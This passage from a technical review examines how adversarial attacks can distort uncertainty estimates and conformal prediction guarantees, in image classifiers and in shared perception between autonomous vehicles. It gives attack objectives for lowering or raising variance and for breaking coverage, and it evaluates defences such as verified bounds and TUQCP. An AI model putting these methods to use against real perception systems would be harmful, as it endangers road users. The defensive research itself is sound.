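Ledda and colleagues explain why such an attack needs larger changes. As the attacker pushes an image from the correct class towards a wrong one, the dropout passes disagree more, so the variance of their predictions rises until the label flips. With further pushing, all the passes predict the wrong class and the variance falls again. An attacker who stops at the first wrong label therefore leaves the image where uncertainty is high, which makes any detector based on uncertainty look better than it is.

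An attacker can also use uncertainty to choose where to attack. *Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues, 2021) caused misclassifications by changing only the parts of an image where the classifier was unsure. Pretend Benign similarly targets regions where the ego vehicle has little evidence.

### Reversing the ranking without changing the answers

An attack can ruin an uncertainty estimate even if it changes no predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made image classifiers less confident when they were right and more confident when they were wrong. For an image *x*, let *κ* be the model's confidence in its predicted class, and let *ε* limit the change to each pixel. The attacked image is

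*x*′ = *x* − *ε* · sign(∇*κ*) if the prediction is right,

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*κ*) if it is wrong.

If the change would alter the predicted class, the attacker halves *ε* and tries again, up to fifteen times. Accuracy stays the same, so someone who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

Galil and El-Yaniv measured how well confidence filters out errors. They kept only the most confident predictions, recorded their error rate, and averaged it over all possible cut-offs. The table shows these averages on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, for an attacker with white-box access. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

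| Model | No attack | *ε* = 0.0005 | *ε* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Ensemble of 3 ResNet50s | 6.5% | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Ensemble of 10 ResNet50s | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 6.9% | 29.2% | 55.3% |
| EfficientNetB0 with adversarial training | 7.3% | 14.5% | 57.0% |

A single ResNet50 is wrong on 24% of the images, so ranking its predictions at random would give an average error of 24%. Ranking them by confidence did slightly worse than this under the smaller attack and much worse under the larger one. With EfficientNetB0 under the larger attack, almost all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong. Even the larger attack changes the image by only about one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

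Dropout didn't help. With thirty dropout passes, the average for another network, MobileNetV2, was 62.3% under the larger attack, compared with 62.5% without dropout. The attack also worked without access to the victim's parameters. When the attacker computed the changes on ten separately trained ResNet50s, the average for the victim ResNet50 rose to 43.7% at *ε* = 0.005.

The attacker needs to know which predictions are right, which Galil and El-Yaniv consider a weakness of the method for large-scale attacks. This would matter less in shared perception, where the attacker controls a vehicle and knows which objects they have invented or moved. The vehicle might also have a good view of other objects whose boxes the attacker wants to make look unreliable.

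### Lowering and raising uncertainty

Ledda and colleagues drop the need for correct labels by changing the uncertainty in the same direction on every input. If *U* is the uncertainty estimate and *δ* the change to the input, the attacker solves

min *γ* · *U*(*x* + *δ*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*,

with *γ* = 1 to lower uncertainty and *γ* = −1 to raise it. Lowering it leads a user to accept bad predictions. Raising it makes every prediction look unreliable, so the user ignores the system or wastes time checking its output.

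In 2023, they tested only the attack that lowers uncertainty. Minimising the variance between dropout passes worked, but it usually worked better to raise the average probability of the class the model already predicted, so that all passes agreed on it. With changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255, their attacks reduced the variance of five-network ensembles on CIFAR-10 to around 10⁻⁶, and that of dropout networks to around 10⁻⁴, without reducing accuracy.

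They also mixed 600 ordinary test images with 900 from a different dataset, CIFAR-100. Without an attack, the uncertainty estimates separated the two groups reasonably well. As the attack on the CIFAR-100 images grew stronger, the models began to reject ordinary images before CIFAR-100 ones.

Ledda and colleagues found ensembles the least robust method they tested, which seems to conflict with Galil and El-Yaniv's finding that ensembles are more robust than a single network. But Ledda and colleagues used a longer search, permitted larger changes and measured how far the variance fell, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv used a single-step attack and measured the ranking of right and wrong predictions. The ensemble's advantage also nearly disappeared at Galil and El-Yaniv's larger attack size, so neither study supports relying on an ensemble against a strong attacker.

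The segmentation example is closer to driving perception. Minimising the variance reduced uncertainty over most of an image but not at the edges of objects, where the label changes from one pixel to the next. When Ledda and colleagues instead pushed every pixel towards "background", uncertainty fell everywhere, including at the edges. Such an attack removes both an object and the uncertainty about it. Unlike a map that only counts the ego vehicle's own laser points, an uncertainty map computed by the network could therefore miss a hidden car for the same reason that a list of boxes does.

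### What adversarial training does

Adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs that someone has attacked, aims to keep predictions correct. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, asked whether it also protects the uncertainty. They used the entropy of the class probabilities as the estimate and ran both kinds of attack. With *f*ₖ as the probability of class *k*, *ŷ* as the predicted class and *c* as the number of classes, the attacker minimises

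−log *f*_ŷ(*x* + *δ*) to lower uncertainty,

−(1/*c*) Σ log *f*ₖ(*x* + *δ*) to raise it.

The first expression is smallest when the predicted class has probability 1, and the second is smallest when all classes are equally likely. An image's uncertainty span is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach for it, so a smaller span leaves the attacker less control.

Ledda and colleagues expected a smaller span for two reasons. Entropy is highest at the boundary between classes, and adversarial training makes that boundary harder to reach. It also makes models less confident to begin with, so a lowering attack has further to go. For two classes and unlimited data, they derive the probability that a robust model should output as

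*α* = *z* − *β*(2*z* − 1),

where *z* is the true probability and *β* is how far an attacker can move the output. If *z* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.1, the model should output 0.82.

They tested 23 publicly available models that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, where entropy can reach 2.30, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, excluding one model with an unreliable result. On ImageNet, where entropy can reach 6.91, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27. An attacker still had considerable control over the uncertainty of these models.

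A small span is not enough for a credibility signal. The CIFAR-10 model with a span of 0.34 was severely underconfident, with confidence on average 0.39 below its accuracy before any attack. A confidence estimate that is always low is hard for an attacker to lower further, but it would give a planner little information.

The more relevant test is whether uncertainty still separates bad inputs from good ones. The researchers mixed 800 images of unfamiliar classes with 8,000 ordinary ones and attacked the unfamiliar images to lower the models' uncertainty about them. For six robust models, AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84 before the attack. It fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of them and to 0.35 for the sixth, which was then usually more certain about unfamiliar images than about ordinary ones.

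Ledda and colleagues included no undefended model in these tests, so the results don't measure how much adversarial training helped. Galil and El-Yaniv compared one network with and without it. Adversarial training halved the average error under the small attack but made no useful difference under the large one (last two rows of the ImageNet table). Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that it prepares a model for large changes that flip the label, but not for small ones that only shift its confidence. Training on attacks against confidence might work better, and Ledda and colleagues mention a proposal by Obadinma and colleagues to do this.

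### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Ordinary attacks are an easier test of a defence than attacks designed to evade it. A proper test must use an attacker who knows the uncertainty formula and any threshold, and can optimise against them. Without such a test, a result like the 96% detection rate on CIFAR-10 applies only to attackers who aren't trying to evade the detector.

Such a test can be too lenient, depending on which attacked image the tester keeps and which objective the attack optimizes. Ledda and colleagues found in 2023 that keeping the first misclassified image gave a weaker attack on uncertainty than keeping the image with the lowest uncertainty. When Galil and El-Yaniv attacked the variance of MobileNetV2's dropout passes directly, the average error among retained predictions rose to 45.3%. It rose to 62.4% when they attacked the confidence of a single pass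 without dropout, even though the user still relied on the variance. A tester who attacks only the uncertainty measure the defence uses could therefore underestimate the danger.

The attack can also fail for technical reasons. In 2024, Ledda and colleagues found by far the smallest span, 0.149, in a CIFAR-10 model, but they marked it as potentially unreliable instead of ranking the model first. The model's design can hide the gradients that PGD follows, so the attack may not have found the right direction. The best available figure for the model's ordinary robustness came from a transfer attack, which doesn't need the model's own gradients.

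### From single images to shared detectors

None of these studies attacked the variance output of a shared detector. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest adapting their method to numerical predictions by treating those with errors above some threshold as wrong and lowering their variance, while raising the variance of the rest. They left this to future work.

In the notation of the feature attacks, where vehicle *a* is dishonest and *σ*² is the predicted variance of one box coordinate, the attacker would solve

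min *γ* · *σ*²(*F*₁, …, *F*ₐ + *δ*, …, *F*ₙ), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ Δ.

An attacker who wants to shift a box and lower its variance together would add a variance term to the loss that moves the box. A white-box attacker can compute the gradients of both, because the position and variance outputs use the same fused features. Direct modelling is easier to attack this way than dropout, since the attacker doesn't have to average over random passes.

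The formula determines how far an attacker could move the stated spread. The table continues the oncoming car example, in which the variance output Σ̂ starts at 0.04 m². We assume that an attacker can lower Σ̂ to 0.01 m² or raise it to 4 m².

| Method | Spread before the attack | After lowering Σ̂ | After raising Σ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct modelling | 0.20 m | 0.10 m | 2.00 m |
| Bootstrap only | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
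| Double-M | 0.36 m | 0.34 m | 1.45 m |

Double-M's constants almost cancel the lowering attack but do not limit the raising attack. A cap on Σ̂ would limit it, but would also prevent the detector from outputting large uncertainty when it is justified. The bootstrap alone is immune to both attacks because it does not use the current frame.

Evidential methods such as ER-CoPe have no constants of this kind. In the earlier example, *ν* = 4 gave an epistemic variance of 0.01 m². If false features raised *ν* to 100 and left the other outputs unchanged, the variance would fall to 0.0004 m², as though the detector had far more evidence for the box.

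The image results don't show how easy such changes would be. In a classifier, the same probabilities determine both the answer and its entropy, so an attacker can lower the entropy just by reinforcing the current answer. A detector outputs variance separately from position, so an attacker might be able to change the variance without moving the box, but doing both could require a larger perturbation than doing either alone.

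A dishonest vehicle may be able to make much larger changes than those in the image tests, because a person might notice a changed photograph but nobody looks at the feature maps that vehicles exchange. Unlike an image attacker, though, it controls only part of the input. Features from honest vehicles could limit its influence on the variance, as they limited the loss of AP in Tu and colleagues' tests.

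One of the two arguments for adversarial training does not apply to box coordinates, because it depends on entropy being highest at the boundary between classes, and a coordinate has no such boundary. That argument therefore gives no reason to expect that training a detector to keep its boxes in place would stop an attacker from raising the boxes' variance.

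## Do conformal guarantees hold against an attacker?

A predicted variance is the network's own estimate, so it doesn't guarantee that the true position lies within a given number of standard deviations. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee by comparing past errors with the spreads the detector predicted for them, then sizing new intervals to contain the true value at a chosen rate. The standard method loses this guarantee under attack. Researchers have found ways to restore it, but most assume a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, which is hard to justify for a feature map from another vehicle.

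### From past errors to an interval

Split conformal prediction, the usual version, leaves the trained detector as it is and needs only a separate set of labelled calibration cases. For one box coordinate, such as a car's distance along its lane, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on each calibration case and note the true value *y*, the predicted value *ŷ* and the predicted standard deviation *σ*.
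2. Compute the score *r* = |*y* − *ŷ*| / *σ*, which is the error measured in predicted spreads.
3. Sort the *n* scores and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the accepted error rate. Call this score *q*.
4. For each new box, output the interval *ŷ* ± *qσ*.

With 99 calibration scores and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so *q* is the 90th smallest score. If *q* is 2 and the detector predicts a spread of 0.3 m for the oncoming car, the interval is ±0.6 m. An overconfident detector has larger scores, so its *q* is larger.

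Su and colleagues rescale spreads this way in MOT-CUP, and TUQCP has a similar step. The defence MADE uses conformal calibration to test senders instead of boxes. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) divides a box's largest coordinate error by a width that a small network predicts. On three image datasets, two of them from driving, this made intervals 46% to 54% narrower on average at about 90% coverage.

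Guaranteed coverage for each coordinate doesn't guarantee the same coverage for the whole box. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives a simple correction for boxes with four coordinates, dividing the allowed error rate equally among them. An error rate of 10% per box becomes 2.5% per coordinate. If errors follow a bell curve, each interval grows from 1.64 to 2.24 standard deviations on either side.

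Conformal prediction can correct very poor boxes when no attacker has altered the data. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) measured how often a predicted box entirely covered the true one, counting only signals that the detector had found. With a target of 90%, the share rose from 10.6% before calibration to 92.1% or 89.4% afterwards, depending on the score used.

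### Why exchangeability matters

Conformal prediction guarantees that a new interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − *α*. The guarantee holds for any detector and any distribution of errors, though the intervals will be wide if the detector is poor. It requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution.

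Suppose we add the new case's score to the 99 calibration scores. If the cases are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The interval contains the true value if the new score is no larger than *q*, which happens for the lowest 90 ranks. The probability is therefore 90%.

This probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, but a car uses only one calibration set. With 99 independent scores, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) corrects for this by raising the quantile level by √(ln(1/*β*) / 2*N*), where *N* is the number of calibration cases and *β* is the accepted chance that the calibration set gives coverage below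 the target. For *β* = 5% and 1,000 cases, the level rises from 90% to 93.9%. With 99 cases, it would exceed 100%, so this correction gives no finite interval.

Frames from one scene are not independent cases. A parked lorry that appears in 100 successive frames may get almost the same score in each. The ten validation scenes of V2X-Sim contain 1,000 frames, but they may carry little more information than ten separate cases.

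A cautious developer could treat each scene as one case and use its largest score. With ten scenes, the position is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, rounded up to 10, so *q* would be the largest score in the whole validation set. The intervals would be much wider, but the guarantee would be stronger. If scenes are exchangeable, there would be at least a 90% probability that the intervals contain the true value for every matched box in a new scene.

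### How an attack breaks the guarantee

An attacker chooses the new case's features to raise its score, so the case is unlike the calibration cases and the rank of its score is no longer random. In the junction example, suppose the attacker shifts the oncoming car's box by 2 m and the predicted spread stays at 0.3 m. The score is then 6.7, above the *q* of 2, and the interval of ±0.6 m misses the true position. The spread would have to be at least 1 m for the interval to reach it.

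Gendler, Weng and colleagues measured this loss for an image classifier in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2022). For a classifier, conformal prediction outputs a set of classes instead of an interval, and coverage is the share of sets that contain the right class. On CIFAR-10, coverage fell from the intended 90% to about 30% under attack.

The loss of coverage depends on the strength of the attack. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues, 2024) used a different network and a very small perturbation, and coverage on the same dataset fell only to 87.8%.

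Some shifts are too small to move the true position outside the interval. If a box is otherwise accurate, a PosePert shift of 0.5 m leaves the true position within the ±0.6 m interval, so a planner that avoids the whole interval has allowed for the error in that frame. But errors can also build up in the tracker, where they reached about 1.4 m in the PosePert tests, and the interval for one frame doesn't allow for them.

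Intervals can also widen in response to an attack, as they did in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*. But nothing guarantees that they widen enough, and an attacker who knows the method could try to stop them from widening. Kumar and colleagues' width network has a similar weakness. It takes the detector's confidence as an input, so an attacker who changes a box's confidence could also change the width of its interval.

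### Average coverage can hide the attacked object

Suppose an attacker shifts 1% of all objects, and every one of their intervals misses the true position. If the other 99% keep their 90% coverage, overall coverage is 0.99 × 90% = 89.1%, even though the shifted objects could include the oncoming car, the only object that matters for the turn. A developer would need about 4,400 independent labelled cases for this 0.9-point drop to reach twice the standard error of the measurement.

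If the attacker hides those objects instead, they are left out of the coverage figure. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a conformal guarantee accounts for missed objects only if developers calibrate the confidence threshold to limit misses or enlarge the boxes until they cover the missed objects. Enlarging boxes is impossible in an image with no detections.

Conformal risk control calibrates the threshold by picking the least cautious setting that keeps an average loss, such as the share of missed objects, below a chosen limit. This would help with a distant car that the detector scores at 0.2 when the threshold is 0.3. It would not help if false features pushed the car's score close to zero, because a threshold that low would also let through many false boxes. The calibration data would also have to be exchangeable with the data on the road.

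Calibrating separately for different groups of objects can reveal some of the differences in coverage that an average hides. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024), for example, reports coverage by class and object size on unattacked driving images. In shared perception, objects that only one collaborator has seen would be a useful group because they are the easiest for an attacker to erase.

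Calibrating each group separately guarantees coverage within each group, but *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* points out that it gives larger prediction sets on average and leaves fewer cases for each calibration. If we divide 99 cases into three equal groups, the standard deviation of coverage within a group rises from about three percentage points to five. Grouping also doesn't restore the guarantee under attack, because the calibration cases in each group still contain no attacks. Developers can't put attacked objects in their own group, since the car doesn't know which objects are under attack.

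### Raising the threshold

Gendler and colleagues restore the guarantee by raising the score threshold *q* by the most that an attack could raise the score, which enlarges the prediction set. Suppose we can prove that false features raise the score for a box coordinate by at most *M* = 3. The interval then uses *q* + *M* = 5 instead of *q* = 2, and grows from ±0.6 m to ±1.5 m. The bound must also allow for changes in the predicted spread *σ*, because halving *σ* doubles the score even if the box stays in place.

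To find *M* for a classifier, they use randomised smoothing. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation *s* to the input many times, average the scores, and apply the inverse normal cumulative distribution function to the average. A perturbation with ℓ2 norm *δ* (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) can raise the resulting score by at most *δ*/*s*. The original score must lie between 0 and 1, so error divided by spread would need rescaling first.

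The type of noise determines which attacks the bound covers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that Gaussian noise protects against perturbations within an ℓ2 limit. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) suggests uniform noise for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes.

The original proof did not allow for error in the average score, which a computer can only estimate from a finite number of noisy copies. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) corrected this, but with even larger prediction sets. When Jeary and colleagues tested the corrected method on CIFAR-10, it returned all ten classes for every image, which guarantees coverage but gives no information. An additional transformation of the scores reduced the average set size to 8.4 classes.

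### Verified bounds on the network's output

Jeary and colleagues replace random noise with neural network verification, which computes limits on a network's output for every input within a distance *ε* of the one it received. If the attacker changed the input by at most *ε*, the original input is in that region, so the network's output for it lies between those limits.

Suppose the verifier shows that the predicted distance to the oncoming car could be anything from 69 to 71 m. If ordinary calibration gives a margin of 0.6 m, the robust interval runs from 68.4 to 71.6 m. Its length is 3.2 m, compared with 1.2 m without an allowance for attacks.

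The method, VRCP, has one version that computes these limits for each new input and another that computes worst-case scores once, during calibration. Jeary and colleagues tested both versions on numerical predictions, which resemble box coordinates more than image classes do. A small network predicted the total reward that simulated agents would earn from their starting positions. The table shows one of three tasks, with a target coverage of 90% and a limit *ε* on the change to each input value.

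| *ε* | Ordinary method: coverage | Ordinary method: length | Limits for each input: coverage | Limits for each input: length | Worst-case calibration: coverage | Worst-case calibration: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87.1% | 0.480 | 92.8% | 0.605 | 91.0% | 0.534 |
| 0.02 | 83.4% | 0.484 | 95.1% | 0.673 | 92.3% | 0.606 |
| 0.04 | 74.5% | 0.490 | 98.5% | 0.855 | 96.6% | 0.806 |

Both versions restored coverage. Under the largest attack, computing limits for each input produced intervals 74% wider than the ordinary method's. Coverage also rose well above the target, so the intervals were wider than this attack required. An attack optimised over several steps might have come closer to the worst case than the single-step attack tested.

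Computing limits for each input took about 0.5 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for a larger one, while a car's lidar produces a new frame every 0.1 seconds. Worst-case calibration avoids this delay on the road, but developers must recalibrate if they change *ε*. Jeary and colleagues also warn that for large networks, exact verification becomes infeasible and approximate limits become too loose to be useful.

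Smoothing is also slow, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes running time as its main weakness. Newer methods try to reduce the computation. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a method that needs only one randomly altered copy of the input.

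*Detection as Regression* (2020) applies a related but non-conformal method to object detectors. It smooths a detector's output to find how far each box could move under a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.36, and marks any box that such a perturbation could remove or relabel. A planner could use this warning, but only for cars that the detector still outputs.

### Attacking the training and calibration data

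Developers can also attack their own data. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* that earlier studies tested robust methods only against weak attacks. On CIFAR images, those studies used an ℓ2 limit of 0.125, while 0.5 is common in research on adversarial defences.

Under standard attacks, ordinary models kept good coverage only because their prediction sets contained almost every class. On normal images, the sets averaged 1.03 of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 2.39 of the hundred CIFAR-100 classes. With adversarial training, the sets under attack averaged 2.54 and 14.29 classes, and coverage was 93% and 92%. The models' single best guess was right for only 48% and 25% of the attacked images, so the larger sets were necessary.

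More accurate models did not always give smaller sets. MART, a refined form of adversarial training, improved accuracy under attack on all four datasets but produced larger sets on all of them. The study reports the same drawback for TRADES, another refinement, but in its table TRADES had smaller sets than plain adversarial training on three of the four.

In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) attack the calibration cases, which raises the scores and therefore the threshold. If the 90th smallest score in the box example rose from 2 to 5, the interval would be ±1.5 m in every frame with the same predicted spread, whether or not that frame was attacked.

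Qian and Xing show that coverage under a given attack increases with the strength of the calibration attack, which makes coverage predictable. If the real and calibration attacks use the same method at the same strength, the calibration and test cases are exchangeable again. If the real attack is weaker than the calibration attack, coverage tends to be too high, and if it is stronger, too low. Hitting the exact target therefore requires knowing the attack's strength, so they aim for a band, such as 88% to 92%, over a range of attack strengths.

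Their theory predicts that a stronger calibration attack moves this range towards stronger attacks without changing its width. In their experiments on image classifiers, the range also widened, while the prediction sets stayed almost the same size. But the calibration and test attacks used the same single gradient step. An attacker who searched for longer could do more damage within the same limit, so giving both attacks the same size limit does not by itself make the calibration and test cases exchangeable.

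### What limit applies to a feature map sent by radio?

All these repairs depend on an assumption about the attack.

| Repair | What developers must assume | Price in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing with the corrected proof | A limit on the attack's ℓ2 norm | 8.4 to 10 of the ten CIFAR-10 classes per set |
| Verified bounds | A limit in a norm that the verifier supports | Intervals 11% to 74% longer in the task above |
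| Adversarial training before calibration | An attack similar in kind and size to those in training | 2.5 classes per set under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.0 for an ordinary model on normal images |
| Attacked calibration data | The attack method and a range of strengths | A higher threshold on honest data too |

The norm used to limit the attack matters as well as the size of the limit. In preliminary trials, Qian and Xing attacked CIFAR-100 images with a limit on the change to each pixel (an ℓ∞ limit). Gendler and colleagues' method, which assumes an ℓ2 limit, did not keep its intended coverage.

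Researchers usually justify a small limit on changes to images by arguing that people would notice a larger change, but nobody looks at feature maps. Researchers testing shared perception chose their own limits, such as Tu and colleagues' 0.1 per feature value or HetPoison's much looser one, and a dishonest sender doesn't have to obey them.

Even a small limit on the change to each value can allow a large ℓ2 norm overall. Suppose a feature map has 100 by 100 cells with 64 values each, or 640,000 values. If an attacker changes each value by 0.1, the ℓ2 norm is 0.1 × √640,000 = 80. Jeary and colleagues set the smoothing noise to twice the attack size, which here would mean a standard deviation of 160. If feature values are usually around 1, the noise would be much larger than the values themselves. With a standard deviation of 1, the allowance *M* would be 80. Transformed scores rarely go above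 3 or 4, so the prediction set would include every possible answer.

The ego vehicle can limit the values it accepts, such as by rejecting any outside the range from 0 to 1. But a robust guarantee needs a limit on how far the received feature map can be from the honest one, which the ego vehicle never sees. Within the accepted range, each value could still be wrong by as much as 1. A verifier would have to consider every feature map in that range, including those for an empty lane and for a car anywhere along it, so the resulting interval could be as long as the visible road.

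Another option is to directly limit how much the score can change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states the guarantee in this form, with the threshold raised by a bound on that change. The ego vehicle could stop shared data from moving a box more than 0.5 m from where its own lidar places it. If an interval of ±0.6 m around the lidar's box has 90% coverage, an interval of ±1.1 m around the merged box has at least the same coverage, whatever the other vehicles send. But the lidar's own interval is narrower, so sharing does not improve the guarantee.

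*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), a study of computer networks, needs no limit on the size of the attacker's changes because it computes scores only from features those changes don't affect. In shared perception, measurements from the ego vehicle's own sensors could serve as such features, provided nobody has interfered with them, but they don't cover objects those sensors can't see, such as a car behind a lorry.

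## Does training under attack make the uncertainty reliable?

A variance output learns from the errors in its training data, and in Double-M and MOT-CUP those errors came only from honest vehicles. Adversarial training adds attacked data so that the detector can learn to keep its boxes correct and the variance output can learn the size of the remaining errors. TUQCP applies this idea to shared perception. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it nearly doubled a detector's accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy by 16 points when every vehicle was honest. Their scores don't show whether wrong boxes get higher uncertainty than correct ones.

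### Adversarial training before TUQCP

Tu and colleagues had already trained V2VNet under attack in their 2021 study, without an uncertainty output. For every training frame, they computed a new change *δ* to a vehicle's feature map and then adjusted the detector's parameters *θ* to reduce the loss that the change caused. With *a* as the attacker and Δ as the size limit, they solved

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ Δ of L(*F*₁, …, *F*ₐ + *δ*, …, *F*ₙ; *θ*) ],

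where L is the detector's ordinary training loss. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimum outside is normal training.

The table shows AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7 for scenes with four vehicles. When there were several attackers, they coordinated their changes.

| Attackers during training | No attack in the test | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
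| 0 | 89.93 | 52.31 | 28.31 | 12.07 |
| 1 | 90.09 | 90.00 | 81.95 | 75.28 |
| 2 | 89.71 | 89.68 | 88.91 | 88.33 |
| 3 | 89.55 | 89.51 | 88.94 | 88.51 |

Training against two attackers raised average precision (AP) under two attackers from 28.31 to 88.91 and lowered it by only 0.22 points when there were no attackers. Training against one attacker slightly raised AP when there were no attackers. But a detector trained against one attacker lost about 15 points when it faced three, so Tu and colleagues conclude that developers must train against a threat at least as strong as the one they expect on the road.

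The test was fairly easy for the defence. The attacker could change each feature value by at most 0.1, took one PGD step per frame, and used the same method that the detector had trained against. A network can learn to resist a single-step attack and still be vulnerable to one that takes more steps.

A limit of 0.1 also means little unless we know how large the feature values are. If training adjusts the feature extractor too, the network could learn to output larger values, so that a change of 0.1 does less harm. An attacker who enlarged the change in proportion could then do as much harm as before.

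*Among Us* (2023) objects that adversarial training in shared perception takes more resources, fails to generalise to unseen attackers, and may slightly reduce accuracy. The paper instead proposes that the ego vehicle choose which messages to use before it combines them. Tu and colleagues also tried a defence that doesn't need a known attack, replacing the averaging inside V2VNet's fusion step with a median. With four vehicles, this raised AP under one attacker from 52.31 to 67.70 and lowered AP on honest data from 89.93 to 87.12. The median protected the detector far less than adversarial training did and reduced accuracy on honest data more.

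### How TUQCP works

TUQCP adds an uncertainty estimate to adversarial training. Developers can apply it to an existing detector that uses early or intermediate fusion, or to one that uses a single vehicle's data. Huang and colleagues describe the training as follows:

1. For each training frame with *N* agents (vehicles or roadside units), pick a random number of attackers between 0 and *N* − 1.
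2. Use PGD to alter the data that these agents share.
3. Run the detector on the mixture of honest and altered data. It outputs class probabilities and box coordinates, and an extra output with the same structure as the coordinate output predicts a standard deviation *σ* for each coordinate.
4. After the training frames, compute a conformal factor *q* from the validation frames, using the ratio of each error to its predicted spread.
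5. Update the detector and the variance output together, then begin the next round.

On the road, the detector makes one pass and multiplies each *σ* by *q*. The attack runs only during training, where each PGD step needs a gradient. A 25-step attack followed by one update therefore requires about 26 gradient computations, compared with one in normal training.

The training loss combines the detector's class loss, its box position loss, and the direct modelling loss, which has a squared-error term and a log term. Double-M had replaced the ordinary position loss with the direct modelling loss, but keeping both helps under attack. Attacks cause large errors, which train the network to predict a large *σ*, and in direct modelling a large *σ* weakens the training signal for correcting the box. The ordinary loss doesn't depend on *σ*, so its signal isn't weakened.

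TUQCP treats every coordinate of every corner as independent. Double-M allowed the two coordinates of one corner to vary together, which matters when a car is diagonal to the map axes, because an error along its length then shifts both coordinates. In the Double-M paper, Su and colleagues compared the two assumptions for the detector that combines raw laser data. AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 70.44 with linked coordinates and 68.95 with independent ones. TUQCP's simpler choice may therefore reduce accuracy slightly.

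The training attack targets the class scores. With *η* as the step size and P as the return to the size limit, each PGD step is

*F*′ ← P( *F*′ + *η* · sign(∇L_class) ).

Huang and colleagues include a minus sign in this formula that would make the classification loss smaller. They write that the attack maximises detection error, and they report large damage, so the sign is probably either a mistake or the result of a loss defined with the opposite sign.

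### Accuracy under attack

Huang and colleagues tested TUQCP on V2X-Sim, the simulated dataset that Su and colleagues used for Double-M. Two of the six agents sharing data were attackers, who could change each value by up to 0.5 over 25 PGD steps. The table gives the results for DiscoNet at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Training | Attack in the test | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 70.8 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 25.3 |
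| Variance output alone | Yes | 40.9 |
| All of TUQCP | Yes | 47.7 |
| All of TUQCP | No | 54.5 |

The attack lowered the ordinary detector's accuracy by 45.5 points, or 64% of its original value. With TUQCP, the same kind of attack lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, or 12%. The defended detector is therefore much steadier, although its loss is smaller partly because its accuracy was lower to begin with.

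The abstract reports an 80.41% improvement in accuracy "compared to the baselines under the same adversarial attacks". This is the mean relative gain over five shared detectors and two IoU thresholds. For DiscoNet in the table, for example, AP rose by 22.4 points from 25.3, a relative gain of 89%.

The 80.41% mean gain excludes the single-vehicle detector, which Huang and colleagues also tested. Including it lowers the mean to about 74%, so the gain for that detector must have been roughly 40%. The exclusion is reasonable for a headline about shared perception, but readers could easily mistake 80.41% for an accuracy level or a rise in AP points.

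Averages of relative gains also give the most weight to the detectors that the attack damaged most. A rise from 10 to 20 counts as 100% and a rise from 50 to 60 as 20%, though both are ten points. Neither measure includes the performance a detector loses when there is no attack.

### The cost when every vehicle is honest

TUQCP lowered DiscoNet's AP on honest data by 16.3 points, from 70.8 to 54.5. This loss is far larger than the "small loss" that *Among Us* mentions, and about 70 times the loss in Tu and colleagues' two-attacker training.

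Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share *p* of frames is attacked, and treat overall AP as approximately the average across frames. The ordinary detector then scores 70.8 − 45.5*p*, and the defended one scores 54.5 − 6.8*p*. TUQCP therefore gives the higher average only if more than about 42% of frames are attacked.

A single attack on the hidden car at the junction could cause a collision, and a developer might accept many small losses in accuracy to prevent it. But the accuracy lost on honest data also includes missed and misplaced cars, and that loss applies on every journey. AP doesn't show which of the two detectors would make more of the dangerous errors.

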